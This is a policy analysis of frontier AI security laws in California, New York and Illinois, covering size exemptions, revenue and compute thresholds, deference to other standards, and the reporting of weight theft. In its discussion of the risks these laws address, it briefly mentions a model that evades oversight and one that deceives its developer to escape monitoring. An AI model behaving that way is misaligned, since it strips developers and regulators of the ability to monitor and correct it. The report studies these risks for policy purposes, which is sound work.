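# Small-Developer Exemptions and Deference to Existing Standards in Frontier AI Security Rules

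## What frontier AI security rules require, and two ways to narrow them

Frontier AI security rules are laws, regulations and contract terms that require developers of the most capable AI models to protect those models from theft and tampering, plan for large-scale harm, and report incidents to the authorities. Most American versions define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (its training compute). California enacted such a law in September 2025, New York approved one that December, and Illinois followed in 2026. The three laws share a template of definitions and thresholds, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Congress also has proposals, including a bipartisan draft that Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws. The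 European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations.

Legislators narrow these rules in two main ways. A size exemption frees developers below a stated revenue, spending or headcount from some or all duties. Under deference, legislators accept another law or standard in place of the rule's own requirements. The developer usually still has a duty, but someone else wrote it, perhaps for another purpose.

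### What the rules protect

The main asset to protect is the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other machines, where the developer can't monitor it, and can train away its refusals. The developer can't take the copy back. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's public archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), therefore requires large developers to address how they secure "unreleased" weights against unauthorized modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". The word "unreleased" excludes models whose weights anyone can already download, while "internal or external parties" covers employees as well as hackers.

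The second concern is a developer's internal systems, which include both the computers that store model weights and the models that staff use in their own work before public release. Under SB 53, a large developer must assess the catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must send summaries of these assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. The law defines catastrophic risk, broadly, as a foreseeable risk that a single incident involving listed kinds of AI-related harm will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

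Before releasing a model, developers give it tools and difficult tasks to find out what it can do, and often let outside evaluators do the same. SB 53 does not count access for evaluation as deployment, so this access does not trigger the transparency report that a developer must publish with a new model. The duty to address the security of model weights still applies during testing. The danger can also come from the model itself, since the law's list of harms includes a model that evades its developer's control.

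### The usual duties

The central document is the frontier AI framework, in which a developer sets out how it assesses catastrophic risk, secures weights and responds to incidents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of an emerging consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish one, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts frameworks, transparency and incident reporting among the main elements of the three state laws. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" cybersecurity and then to comply with its own description. It does not set a minimum level of protection, such as a level on the scale developed by RAND, a research institute, which grades defences from SL1 to SL5 by the attacker they can withstand. The security that an exemption removes is therefore the difference between what a developer would have published and followed under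 the law and what it does anyway, and this difference cannot be determined from the statute.

European law is more direct on this point. In their paper on thresholds, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung list an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure among the AI Act's duties for the largest general-purpose models.

Incident reports cover what the American laws call critical safety incidents. California allows 15 days from discovery, while the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* allows 72 hours in its engrossed text (a late draft that precedes the enrolled version). Both require notice within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. Both also count the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer whose stolen weights have not yet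 been used may have nothing to report under that heading. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced, counts unauthorized access even without death or injury.

Illinois also requires an annual audit, starting in 2028. An independent auditor checks whether a large developer has complied with the framework and disclosure duties, and the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Neither may hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

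### Ways of measuring size

A legislature that wants to exempt small developers has to define "small." In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) sort possible thresholds into those based on properties of the developer, the cost of building the model, properties of the model, and its impact on the public. They also consider when a developer can know each figure, how hard it is to measure, and whether an outsider can verify it.

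Training compute does well on all three counts. Developers can estimate it before training begins, there are fairly authoritative methods for counting it, and the companies that run data centres may be able to check it. It is weaker as a guide to danger. Better algorithms produce the same ability with fewer operations, and a developer can use less training compute to give a small model much of a large one's ability by training it on the large model's outputs, which is called distillation. Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses to answer questions. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and would use it only as an initial filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues reach a similar conclusion.

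Training cost measures the same effort in money. California's vetoed SB 1047 used it, and it reflects what a developer can afford better than an operation count does. But two developers can pay very different amounts for the same training run if one owns its chips and the other rents them. As computing gets cheaper, the cost of training a model of the same ability also falls below a fixed dollar threshold. Bommasani and colleagues consider monetary cost hard to calibrate across developers.

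Revenue is a company's sales, usually over a year and including its affiliates, and accountants already calculate it. It indicates ability to pay, but a regulator can learn almost nothing about the model from it. A laboratory can operate on investors' money for years and train a very capable system before it sells much, so a revenue threshold can miss it. The threshold can also cover a large retailer or bank that is only trying out AI, but this rarely happens when the law also requires that the company have developed a frontier model, as the state laws do.

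A threshold based on development spending covers laboratories that have investors but few customers. The U.S. House of Representatives bill counts money spent on AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, however the company records it in its accounts. Spending on security therefore moves a developer closer to the threshold, although this can hardly matter at the sums in the bill. Development spending is harder to measure at a diversified technology company, which shares chips, buildings and engineers among many products and has some latitude in assigning their costs.

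Labour law commonly uses headcount to define small businesses. Federal workplace-safety rules partly exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping injury logs. Headcount is a poor measure for frontier AI because developers rely heavily on capital and chips, which staff numbers don't reflect. Bommasani and colleagues observe that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look relatively small by this measure, and they advise against customary company-level thresholds that ignore how the AI industry works.

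Tested capability, meaning how well a model performs at tasks such as finding software flaws or assisting with weapons, is most closely tied to the harm that the laws address. But test results arrive after the weights exist, and a thief could steal the weights before then, so a rule triggered by test results would not cover the training period. Evaluators also disagree about which tests to trust. Koessler and colleagues warn that thresholds based on estimated risk may tempt companies to produce low estimates, and a developer that runs its own capability tests faces a similar temptation.

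Drafters often combine measures, and whether they join them with "and" or "or" matters as much as the numbers they choose. A law that covers only developers above both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold exempts any developer that stays under either one, whereas joining the thresholds with "or" exempts only developers that stay under both. Self-assessment is another weak point under any measure. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI law that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, which led to widespread non-reporting.

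### The case for sparing small developers, and the case against

The economic argument for an exemption rests on fixed costs. A model's weights need the same guards, monitoring staff and isolated computers whether the model has a thousand customers or a million. Suppose, for illustration, that an adequate security programme costs $10 million a year. That is 2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales but 20% for one with $50 million, which could decide whether the smaller company trains a frontier model at all.

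How strong this is depends on how much of the cost is fixed. If *F* is the fixed part, *v* the part that grows with each dollar of revenue, and *R* revenue, the burden as a share of revenue is *F/R + v*, and only the first term is larger for smaller companies. If $4 million of the larger company's hypothetical $10 million cost is fixed and the other $6 million scales with revenue, the smaller company pays $4.6 million, or 9.2% of its revenue, which is still heavy but less than half the earlier figure. Revenue may also be the wrong measure. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in yearly development spending would devote 1% of that spending to the full $10 million programme.

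Supporters of exemptions also argue that if compliance keeps newcomers out, a few incumbents will control the technology, and customers and the state will depend on them. SB 53's findings state the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". PYMNTS, a business news outlet, reported that two large companies, IBM and Meta, opposed New York's bill as unworkable for small developers. The bill's sponsor, Assemblyman Alex Bores, answered that it would reach only companies that spent at least $100 million on training frontier models.

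Regulators' time is also limited. An agency with a handful of specialists can read five frameworks closely, but not fifty. Banking law concentrates supervision on the largest banks, with heightened scrutiny for those with $250 billion or more in assets. Bommasani and colleagues treat focusing regulators' attention as one of the ordinary purposes of a threshold.

The objection to exempting small developers is that stolen weights do the same harm whoever owned them, and an attacker who wants a certain capability will look for the cheapest place to get it. If five developers have equally capable models, and stealing the weights would cost $50 million from each of four developers but $1 million from the fifth, the attacker can get the capability for $1 million. A law that doubles the defences of the four and exempts the fifth does not change that price. The law also cannot rely on the fifth developer's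 self-interest. That developer has some reason to guard its weights because they are a valuable asset, but most of the damage from a misused model would fall on other people.

This argument is inferred from incentives, not from records of whom attackers have targeted, and it holds only if the models are close substitutes. A thief gains less if the exempt developer's model is well behind, and little if a comparable model is already free to download. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether the size threshold tracks capability. Bommasani and colleagues doubt that company-level measures do, and cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small organisation with an influential model. California's legislature left the question open, acknowledging in the findings of SB 53 (AGORA's copy) that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that further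 legislation may then be necessary.

An exemption can be partial. California exempts smaller frontier developers from the framework requirement but still requires incident reports and a basic transparency report from them. A partial exemption fits the fixed-cost argument if paperwork is the main expense. If guards and isolated computers are the main expense, the exemption saves money by removing the duty that concerns the model weights.

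### Forms of deference

Legislators can make room for outside rules in several ways, which differ in how much of the original duty survives.

| Form | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Citing a standard | The rule keeps its own duty and points developers to outside standards | SB 53, in AGORA's copy, requires a framework to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards |
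| Deemed compliance | Meeting a named outside rule counts in law as meeting this one | California may let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reports |
| Presumption of conformity | Authorities assume that whoever follows an approved standard complies, unless evidence shows otherwise | The EU AI Act gives this benefit to developers that follow its harmonised standards, for the duties those standards cover |
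| Sector carve-out | The rule leaves out organisations that another regime already covers | Virginia's consumer privacy law omits financial institutions under the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act |
| Preemption | A higher level of government displaces the rules of a lower one | The draft that Future of Privacy Forum describe contains a three-year clause restricting the states |

Deemed compliance and preemption differ in who can act when a developer falls short. Under California's version of deemed compliance, a developer that opts for a federal rule and then breaks it has violated state law, so the state can still penalise it. Preemption can remove that power. A federal law that sets a floor leaves stricter state rules in force, while one that sets a ceiling overrides them. Deemed compliance can also rely on foreign rules. SB 3444, a separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly, would deem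 a developer compliant with one of its central requirements if the developer had a similar safety protocol and agreed to be bound by safety and security requirements under the EU AI Act.

The most obvious reason to defer to existing standards is to avoid duplication. A developer that answers to several governments may have to report one incident on several forms, with different deadlines, while the same engineers are trying to contain it. Bommasani and colleagues recommend consolidating reports to avoid "reporting fatigue", and the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents the FRONTIER Act's uniform national standard as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. A new AI agency writing its own controls would also lack the experience behind established standards. Auditors already know how to check them, suppliers sell equipment that meets them, and standards bodies have had years to correct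 requirements that failed in practice.

That experience may concern a different threat. Standards for customer records are meant to keep many small files confidential and to ensure that the people in them are notified after a breach. Model weights are a single asset of enormous value, and a thief needs to copy them only once. A conventional cyber-incident rule would probably cover that theft, but it may have no category for a model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring. The state laws list such deception as a critical safety incident if it materially increases catastrophic risk. A company could then be properly certified without having examined that danger.

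The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text is drafted to address this objection. It accepts a federal rule as a substitute only if that rule addresses catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways, has incident-reporting requirements at least as strict, and requires large developers to undergo comparable independent audits. The stricter such a test is, the less likely any existing standard is to pass it, and developers have to comply with both the state's rules and any standard that fails.

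## California's vetoed SB 1047: a line drawn by training cost

California's legislature first tried to regulate frontier models in 2024, a year before it passed SB 53, with a bill that used training cost to exempt small developers. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill, SB 1047, that February. Both houses passed it in late August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The bill never became law, so its effect on security can't be measured, but its successive drafts show how legislators narrowed it while startups and investors campaigned against it.

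### The coverage test

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) based its duties on the model, regardless of the company's size. It covered a model if the developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million. This cost excluded salaries and data. Developers were to calculate it from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training, so a company that owned its chips would reach about the same figure as one that rented them.

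A separate test applied to fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on additional data. A fine-tuned model counted as a new covered model if it started from a covered model and the fine-tuning both used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Whoever did the fine-tuning took on the full duties of a developer.

If the price of computing falls far enough, the bill's cost conditions exempt larger training runs. At $1 per 10^18 operations, a run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million. If the price halves, the same run costs $50 million and the bill no longer covers it, so a developer could use up to 2×10^26 operations without any duties. Fine-tuning with 3×10^25 operations costs $30 million at the first price, so the $10 million condition exempts fine-tuning runs above that size only if the price falls by more than two-thirds. From 2027 a state agency could have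 reset the compute thresholds every year, but according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, it could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with consumer prices.

### What a covered developer had to do

SB 1047 would have required a developer to put in place, before training began, reasonable administrative, technical and physical protections against unauthorized access to the model, its misuse, and unsafe modification. The protections had to suit the risk, including the risk from "advanced persistent threats", the bill's term for skilled attackers with significant resources. This went further than SB 53, which leaves the level of protection to the developer.

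SB 1047's final text covered theft of model weights under the words "unauthorized access". The California Legislature's June 5 draft had explicitly required developers to prevent the weights from being stolen or escaping their custody. The final text dropped that wording but kept theft in the list of incidents that developers had to report to the Attorney General within 72 hours. The theft had to demonstrably increase the risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Unlike SB 53, the bill did not require a death or injury before a theft became reportable.

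A developer also had to be able to carry out a full shutdown, which meant stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of every copy and derivative that the developer controlled. Before doing so, it had to consider whether the shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies that ran large computing clusters also had to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut off their access.

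The bill also required developers to write a safety and security protocol and publish a redacted version, test models before release, and undergo an annual independent audit from 2026. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model. Violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety carried a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a model just above the threshold, the maximum penalties would be about $10 million and $30 million.

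SB 1047 deferred very little to outside standards. The final text would have required developers to "consider" guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and similar bodies, whereas the June draft would have required them to implement it. Its duties would also have applied on top of those in other laws, so meeting a federal rule would not have counted as meeting California's. The main exception was for contractors, who could have disregarded requirements that strictly conflicted with a federal contract.

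### The startup campaign

The original bill did not include the $100 million condition. Wiener announced it at a public meeting, as Transformer reported in *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. The legislature added it in June, and further changes followed over the summer.

| Version | Initial training | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | More than 10^26 operations, or enough to expect performance equal to such a model's in 2024 | A fine-tuned copy remained a derivative of the original model |
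| June 5 | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | A separate model if fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original training compute |
| Mid-June proposal | Unchanged | At least 3×10^25 operations, at any cost |
| Final text | Unchanged | At least 3×10^25 operations and more than $10 million |

Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed the mid-June version in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) and wrote that the bill would not create "exorbitant costs for startups", since only the legislature could change the $100 million figure. Startups were not persuaded. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reports that more than 140 technology companies signed an opposing letter organised by Y Combinator, an investor in very young companies. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI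 developers, sent Wiener a long legal critique on August 2.

Andreessen Horowitz claimed that early-stage startups routinely spend more than $100 million on training, citing several that had raised more than that from investors. But investors' money also pays for staff, data, abandoned experiments and serving customers, while the bill counted only the cost of the computing used to train one model. Pistillo and Villalobos, whose work on loopholes is discussed below, knew of no model trained with more than 10^26 operations even at the end of 2024, so on the public record the bill would have covered no developer at the time of the campaign.

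The firm's argument about the future was stronger. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a report proposing that regulators approve frontier models before release, spending on the largest training runs was doubling every nine months and would reach $1 billion for a single model by 2027 if the trend held. A startup that always spent a tenth as much as the leaders would have gone from about $10 million in 2024 to about $100 million in 2027, and adjusting the threshold for consumer prices would hardly have helped it. Whether that is a flaw depends on the threshold's purpose. A threshold meant to spare companies that are small relative to the leaders has to rise with the leaders' spending, but one meant to track danger should stay where it is, or even fall as training methods improve. In 2027, $100 million of computing would probably buy a more capable model than it did in 2024, and the Assembly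 Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as aimed at models more advanced than any then known to exist.

Andreessen Horowitz also compared the compute threshold with export controls from the 1990s, whose limits on "supercomputers" would apply to today's phones. Those controls were based on a machine's speed, whereas SB 1047's threshold was based on the total number of operations in a training run. At the 15.8 trillion operations per second that the firm quoted, an iPhone 14 would take about 200,000 years to perform the 10^26 operations in SB 1047's threshold.

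Companies that build on other people's models worried instead that fine-tuning would make them liable. The June 5 draft gave them good reason, because a startup could not tell whether it had passed 25% of the original training compute without a figure that the original developer might keep secret. The draft therefore required developers to share enough information to work it out, in a clause that the blog post *SB 1047 Is Weakened* reproduces. The next version removed that problem by using a fixed threshold of 3×10^25 operations, but it set no dollar minimum. Andreessen Horowitz objected that the threshold would apply regardless of cost and that at least three existing models already exceeded it. However, the firm was counting those models' entire training, while the bill counted only fine-tuning, and only when the starting model was itself covered.

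Legislators answered the objection about cost with amendments on August 15. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explains that anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model would not be a developer and would have no obligations, and that no agency could lower that figure. Earlier fine-tuning by someone else would not count towards the total. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, but the final text matches his description.

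Developers who publish their weights had more left to worry about. Many feared they would have to shut down copies on other people's computers. Wiener denied this in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), and the final definition of a shutdown covers only models that the developer controls. But the duty to take reasonable care extended to derivatives of a covered model whether or not the developer controlled them, so before releasing weights a developer had to consider what others might turn the model into. The August amendments softened this by excluding harms that the developer's model had not caused or materially enabled. They could not remove the tension, because a developer cannot withdraw published weights if a dangerous modification turns up later. The objection was serious for open models large enough to be covered, but it had little bearing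 on the typical startup.

The most heated dispute was over whether developers could go to prison. The bill originally required them to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, and Y Combinator warned in its letter that they could be jailed for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie. Andreessen Horowitz answered that company officers would have to swear to estimates of risks that nobody understands well, and would need expensive lawyers to do it. The August amendments removed the perjury penalty. Only developers that spent more than $100 million on a training run, or more than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model, would have needed those lawyers. A hypothetical legal bill of $1 million would add less than 1% to the cost of the training run and less than 10% to the cost of the fine-tuning.

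### The veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". His objection was nearly the opposite of the startups' argument that the bill covered too much. He also objected that the bill ignored where a model was used, and so applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions.

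Newsom raised a reasonable possibility, but he named no small model that had shown such danger. His point supports covering more models, yet the veto left small models as unregulated as before and spared large ones from the bill's requirements too. A "false sense of security" would justify the veto only if the law made people so much less careful about small models that they were worse off than with no law at all, and Newsom gave no evidence that it would.

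A much lower compute threshold for every model would widen coverage, but it would reach the startups whose innovation Newsom also wanted to protect. Lowering the threshold only for particular kinds of model would affect fewer startups. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 took this approach, setting a general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations but only 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA.

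A capability test fits Newsom's words best, since he asked whether the state should evaluate a system's "actual risks" regardless of its cost and computing power. Such a test can supplement a compute threshold but cannot replace it, because it would leave the training period uncovered. SB 1047 already required capability tests for models above its thresholds, but it lacked a way to cover a dangerous model below them. Until June, its clause on equal performance had partly done so. The legislature deleted that clause in the same round of amendments that added the $100 million condition to protect startups, and so widened the gap that Newsom later complained about. Even the deleted clause would have caught only part of what he feared, since it relied on benchmarks of general performance, and a model that excels at designing pathogens and little else could score poorly on those.

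Newsom still supported regulation in his veto message, writing that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that safety protocols "must be adopted". SB 53, which he signed a year later, does not resolve his objection to SB 1047. According to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it keeps the compute threshold and reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

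His second objection, about where a model is used, is weak when applied to theft, because a thief can put stolen weights to any use, even if their owner used the model only to summarise emails. Zvi Mowshowitz made a related criticism in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, that the state has no way to enforce limits on use once developers have built an unsafe system.

### The fine-tuning loophole

Fine-tuning also gives developers a way around a compute threshold. A developer could train a model with 9×10^25 operations, just under the usual threshold of 10^26, and then fine-tune it with another 2×10^25. The total is 1.1×10^26, but if the law counts only the initial training, the model stays exempt. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) points out that Executive Order 14110 did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. The EU AI Act refers to the "cumulative"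 computation used in training. SB 1047's fine-tuning test would not have covered the model in this example, because it applied only when the starting model was already covered. The bill also did not specify whether fine-tuning counted towards the main threshold.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose adding fine-tuning to the total once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They chose 15% because, in the results they examined, fine-tuning produced a statistically significant gain in a language model's general performance, about 2%, once it reached 14.4% of the original compute. In the example above, fine-tuning comes to 22% of the original, so it would count and push the model past the threshold. A developer who stayed just under both limits could still use up to about 1.15×10^26 operations without being covered. They caution that their estimates of compute savings come from experiments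 other researchers designed for different purposes.

The 15% rule would do little to address Newsom's concern about specialised models. Pistillo and Villalobos describe three model families, including one fine-tuned for mathematics, whose developers used less than 10% of the original compute for fine-tuning. They also note that fine-tuning can have a large effect on narrow tasks. A developer could therefore make a model much better at one dangerous task while staying well below 15%.

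The rule would also bring back the difficulty that startups had with the June 5 draft. Applying a percentage threshold requires knowing how much compute was used to train the original model, and a startup building on another company's model may not know that. SB 1047's fixed threshold of 3×10^25 operations avoided this problem, but the share of the original compute it represented varied by model, from 30% for a model trained with 10^26 operations to only 3% for one trained with 10^27.

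## The $500 million revenue line in California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, closes the fine-tuning loophole described above by adding together the computing used in a model's original training run and in any later fine-tuning. The developer who used 9×10^25 operations and then another 2×10^25 would therefore have a frontier model. The law defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and has used or intends to use more than 10^26 operations. Read literally, this counts only the person's own computing, so a startup that fine-tunes someone else's model stays outside the law unless its own work passes that threshold. The startup also need not find out how much computing the other company used.

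SB 53 has a condition on the developer's revenue instead of SB 1047's condition on training cost. New York and Illinois have since adopted the same approach.

### The two tiers

A frontier developer counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), most of the law's requirements apply only to developers that pass both the compute and revenue thresholds, and in October 2025 outside analysts put only a few models above the compute threshold.

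An affiliate is any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. A laboratory with no revenue is therefore in the upper tier if its parent company has more than $500 million in revenue from any source. But if a technology company holds a minority stake in a laboratory without controlling it, the laboratory counts only its own revenue, however much the technology company has invested.

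The law also applies the $500 million threshold to revenue from the previous calendar year. A laboratory that earns $50 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would stay in the lower tier through 2027 and take on the heavier duties in January 2028. A company growing that fast could train and release a whole generation of models during the delay.

### How the line reached $500 million

When SB 53 came before the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July 2025, it had no revenue test and applied to anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The bill's findings at that stage included the claim that this threshold "captures only highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars". The enacted law omits that finding.

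The committee's amendments of July 16 added a second condition, annual revenue above $100 million. The aim was to avoid over-burdening smaller startups, according to the July analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Staff took the figure from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published nine days earlier. They also presented the change as a response to Bommasani and colleagues' doubts about training compute. That justification is weak because the same experts advised against generic company-level tests, and a revenue condition exempts some developers regardless of the risk they pose.

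In September the legislature raised the figure to $500 million. A second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this among several changes made "to address opposition concerns" and gives no other reason for the number. The same amendments created the lower tier. Before that, a developer below the revenue line would have had no obligations under the bill. The table shows how the three versions would have applied to three hypothetical companies, each with a model above 10^26 operations.

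| Version of SB 53 | $50 million revenue | $300 million revenue | $600 million revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early July: no revenue test | All duties | All duties | All duties |
| July 16 amendments: above $100 million | No duties | All duties | All duties |
| September, as enacted: above $500 million | Basic duties | Basic duties | All duties |

The enacted law is thus stricter than the July compromise for the smallest companies and more lenient for those with revenue between $100 million and $500 million.

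Other changes in the same round helped developers of every size. The July text defined any unauthorized access to a model's weights as a critical safety incident, but the September text required that the access result in death or injury. The legislature also dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The narrower definition may matter more for the security of model weights than the revenue line does, because it applies even to the largest developers.

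### What a smaller developer owes and what it escapes

| Subject | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework, including security of weights | No duty | Write, publish and follow one; review it yearly; publish and justify material changes within 30 days |
| Transparency report with each new model | Basic facts such as release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | The same, plus summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
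| Risk from the developer's own use of its models | No duty | Send summaries of assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The same |
| Public statements | Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it | The same, plus no false statement about following the framework |
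| Whistleblowers | Do not silence or punish staff who raise serious dangers; tell them their rights | The same, plus an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates |
| Civil penalty under the Act | None stated | Up to $1 million per violation |

A smaller developer's transparency report has to contain little more than an ordinary product page. It must give the company's website, a way to contact the company, the kinds of output the model produces and a few similar facts, but it need not mention danger or security. Lawfare still considers it a strength of the law that companies must publish this basic information before they earn any revenue.

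Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the Act's penalty clause, which covers failure to report, applies only to large ones. A smaller developer that fails to report faces no fine under the Act, though the Attorney General might find grounds for action under another statute. Employees have a stronger position. If a frontier developer of any size punishes a worker for raising a protected concern, the worker can sue, ask for an injunction and recover legal fees. Once the worker shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure.

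### Weight security below the line

SB 53's duties mention securing model weights only in the list of subjects that a framework must address. Only large developers must have a framework, so a smaller one has no duty to explain how it protects its weights or to follow any plan for doing so. It can decline to discuss how it manages catastrophic risk, though it must not lie about it.

The whistleblower rules offer some indirect protection. They cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which would often include the engineers who guard the weights. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from the "storage" of a model, so an engineer at a small laboratory who reasonably believed that poorly guarded weights posed a specific and substantial danger to public safety could report it to the Attorney General with legal protection.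 This safeguard depends on an employee recognising the weakness and being willing to report it. The rules do not protect outside specialists hired to test the company's defences, because the September amendments removed contractors from the protected group.

SB 53 sets no minimum level of security, so the exemption mainly spares developers from making a public commitment and from being penalised for breaking it. The exemption matters more when a laboratory would promise strong security to reassure customers but, without a legal obligation, weaken it under pressure to release a product.

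### New York's change of test

New York's RAISE Act had no revenue test when the legislature passed it in 2025. According to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, that version used a compute threshold similar to California's and added a floor of $100 million in computing costs. It also covered models made by distillation. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language.

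The amendments shifted the heavier duties from companies that spend heavily on AI to companies with high revenue from any source, provided they have a frontier model. Under the passed bill, a laboratory with $20 million in revenue that spent $300 million on computing to train a model with more than 10^26 operations would have had to meet the full requirements. Under the amended law, it falls below the $500 million revenue line and has no duty to publish a framework. A retailer with $50 billion in sales that trained a model above 10^26 operations for $60 million would have been exempt under the passed bill, but the amended law applies to it in full.

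The distillation clause widened the set of covered models more than the set of covered companies. Once a company fell under the bill, its duties could extend to a small distilled model with much of a large one's ability. Under California's language, however, the computing used to train the large model does not count towards the small one's total unless the developer made the small model by modifying the large one directly. Even a large developer can therefore leave its distilled models out of its framework, and their weights may be easier to steal because the files are smaller and more machines can run them.

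The passed bill also had an exemption for academic research. SB 53 has none, which matters more under a revenue test because a large university with teaching hospitals can take in more than $500 million a year. If it trained a frontier model in California, it would owe the same duties as a major AI company. In practice, few universities can afford the computing needed to train one. According to the committee's September analysis, academic institutions lack the computing power to do research at the scale of large developers.

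The passed bill was stricter than SB 53 on incident reports and fines. It required developers to report a critical incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. CCIA, a technology trade association, objected to the bill's fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois uses the same two-tier structure in SB 315, its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The main addition is an annual independent audit for large developers from 2028. A company that passes $500 million in revenue will then need both a framework and an audit of whether it follows that framework.

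Audits address a weakness in California's law, SB 53. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. California's committee had accepted much the same argument in July 2025, comparing self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. The committee's amendments delayed audits until 2030 because commenters had called the market for AI auditors immature. Illinois's audit requirement starts two years earlier, which gives the market less time to develop.

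An audit of this kind can establish that a company follows its framework, for example by limiting who can copy the weights, but not that those limits would stop a capable attacker. Smaller developers in Illinois are exempt from the audit, but an auditor would have little to check at a developer without a framework.

The common definition saves companies from having to work out their status under three different tests. But it also lets a developer with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue avoid the framework, and with it the weight-security duty, in all three states. If New York had kept its training-cost test, a laboratory that spent heavily on training but had little revenue would still have faced full duties in one large state.

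### What revenue measures

Critics of the revenue line object that a company's total sales don't measure how much AI work it does or how dangerous its models are. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet argued this to the committee in September 2025, under a heading that urged a focus on "model risk, not developer size". Like Bommasani and colleagues, they cited DeepSeek. They also wrote that the amended bill covered models above the compute threshold only if the developer had at least $500 million in revenue, but this ignored the duties the bill placed on developers in the lower tier. Two of these groups represent large technology companies, which would benefit if a dispute over the exemption delayed or weakened the bill. Their argument may still be right, but it supports extending the framework to smaller frontier developers at least as strongly as it supports relaxing the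 framework for large ones.

The rare bank or retailer that trains a frontier model would also fall into the upper tier, but it can afford to protect the weights, and thieves have as much reason to steal them as another developer's.

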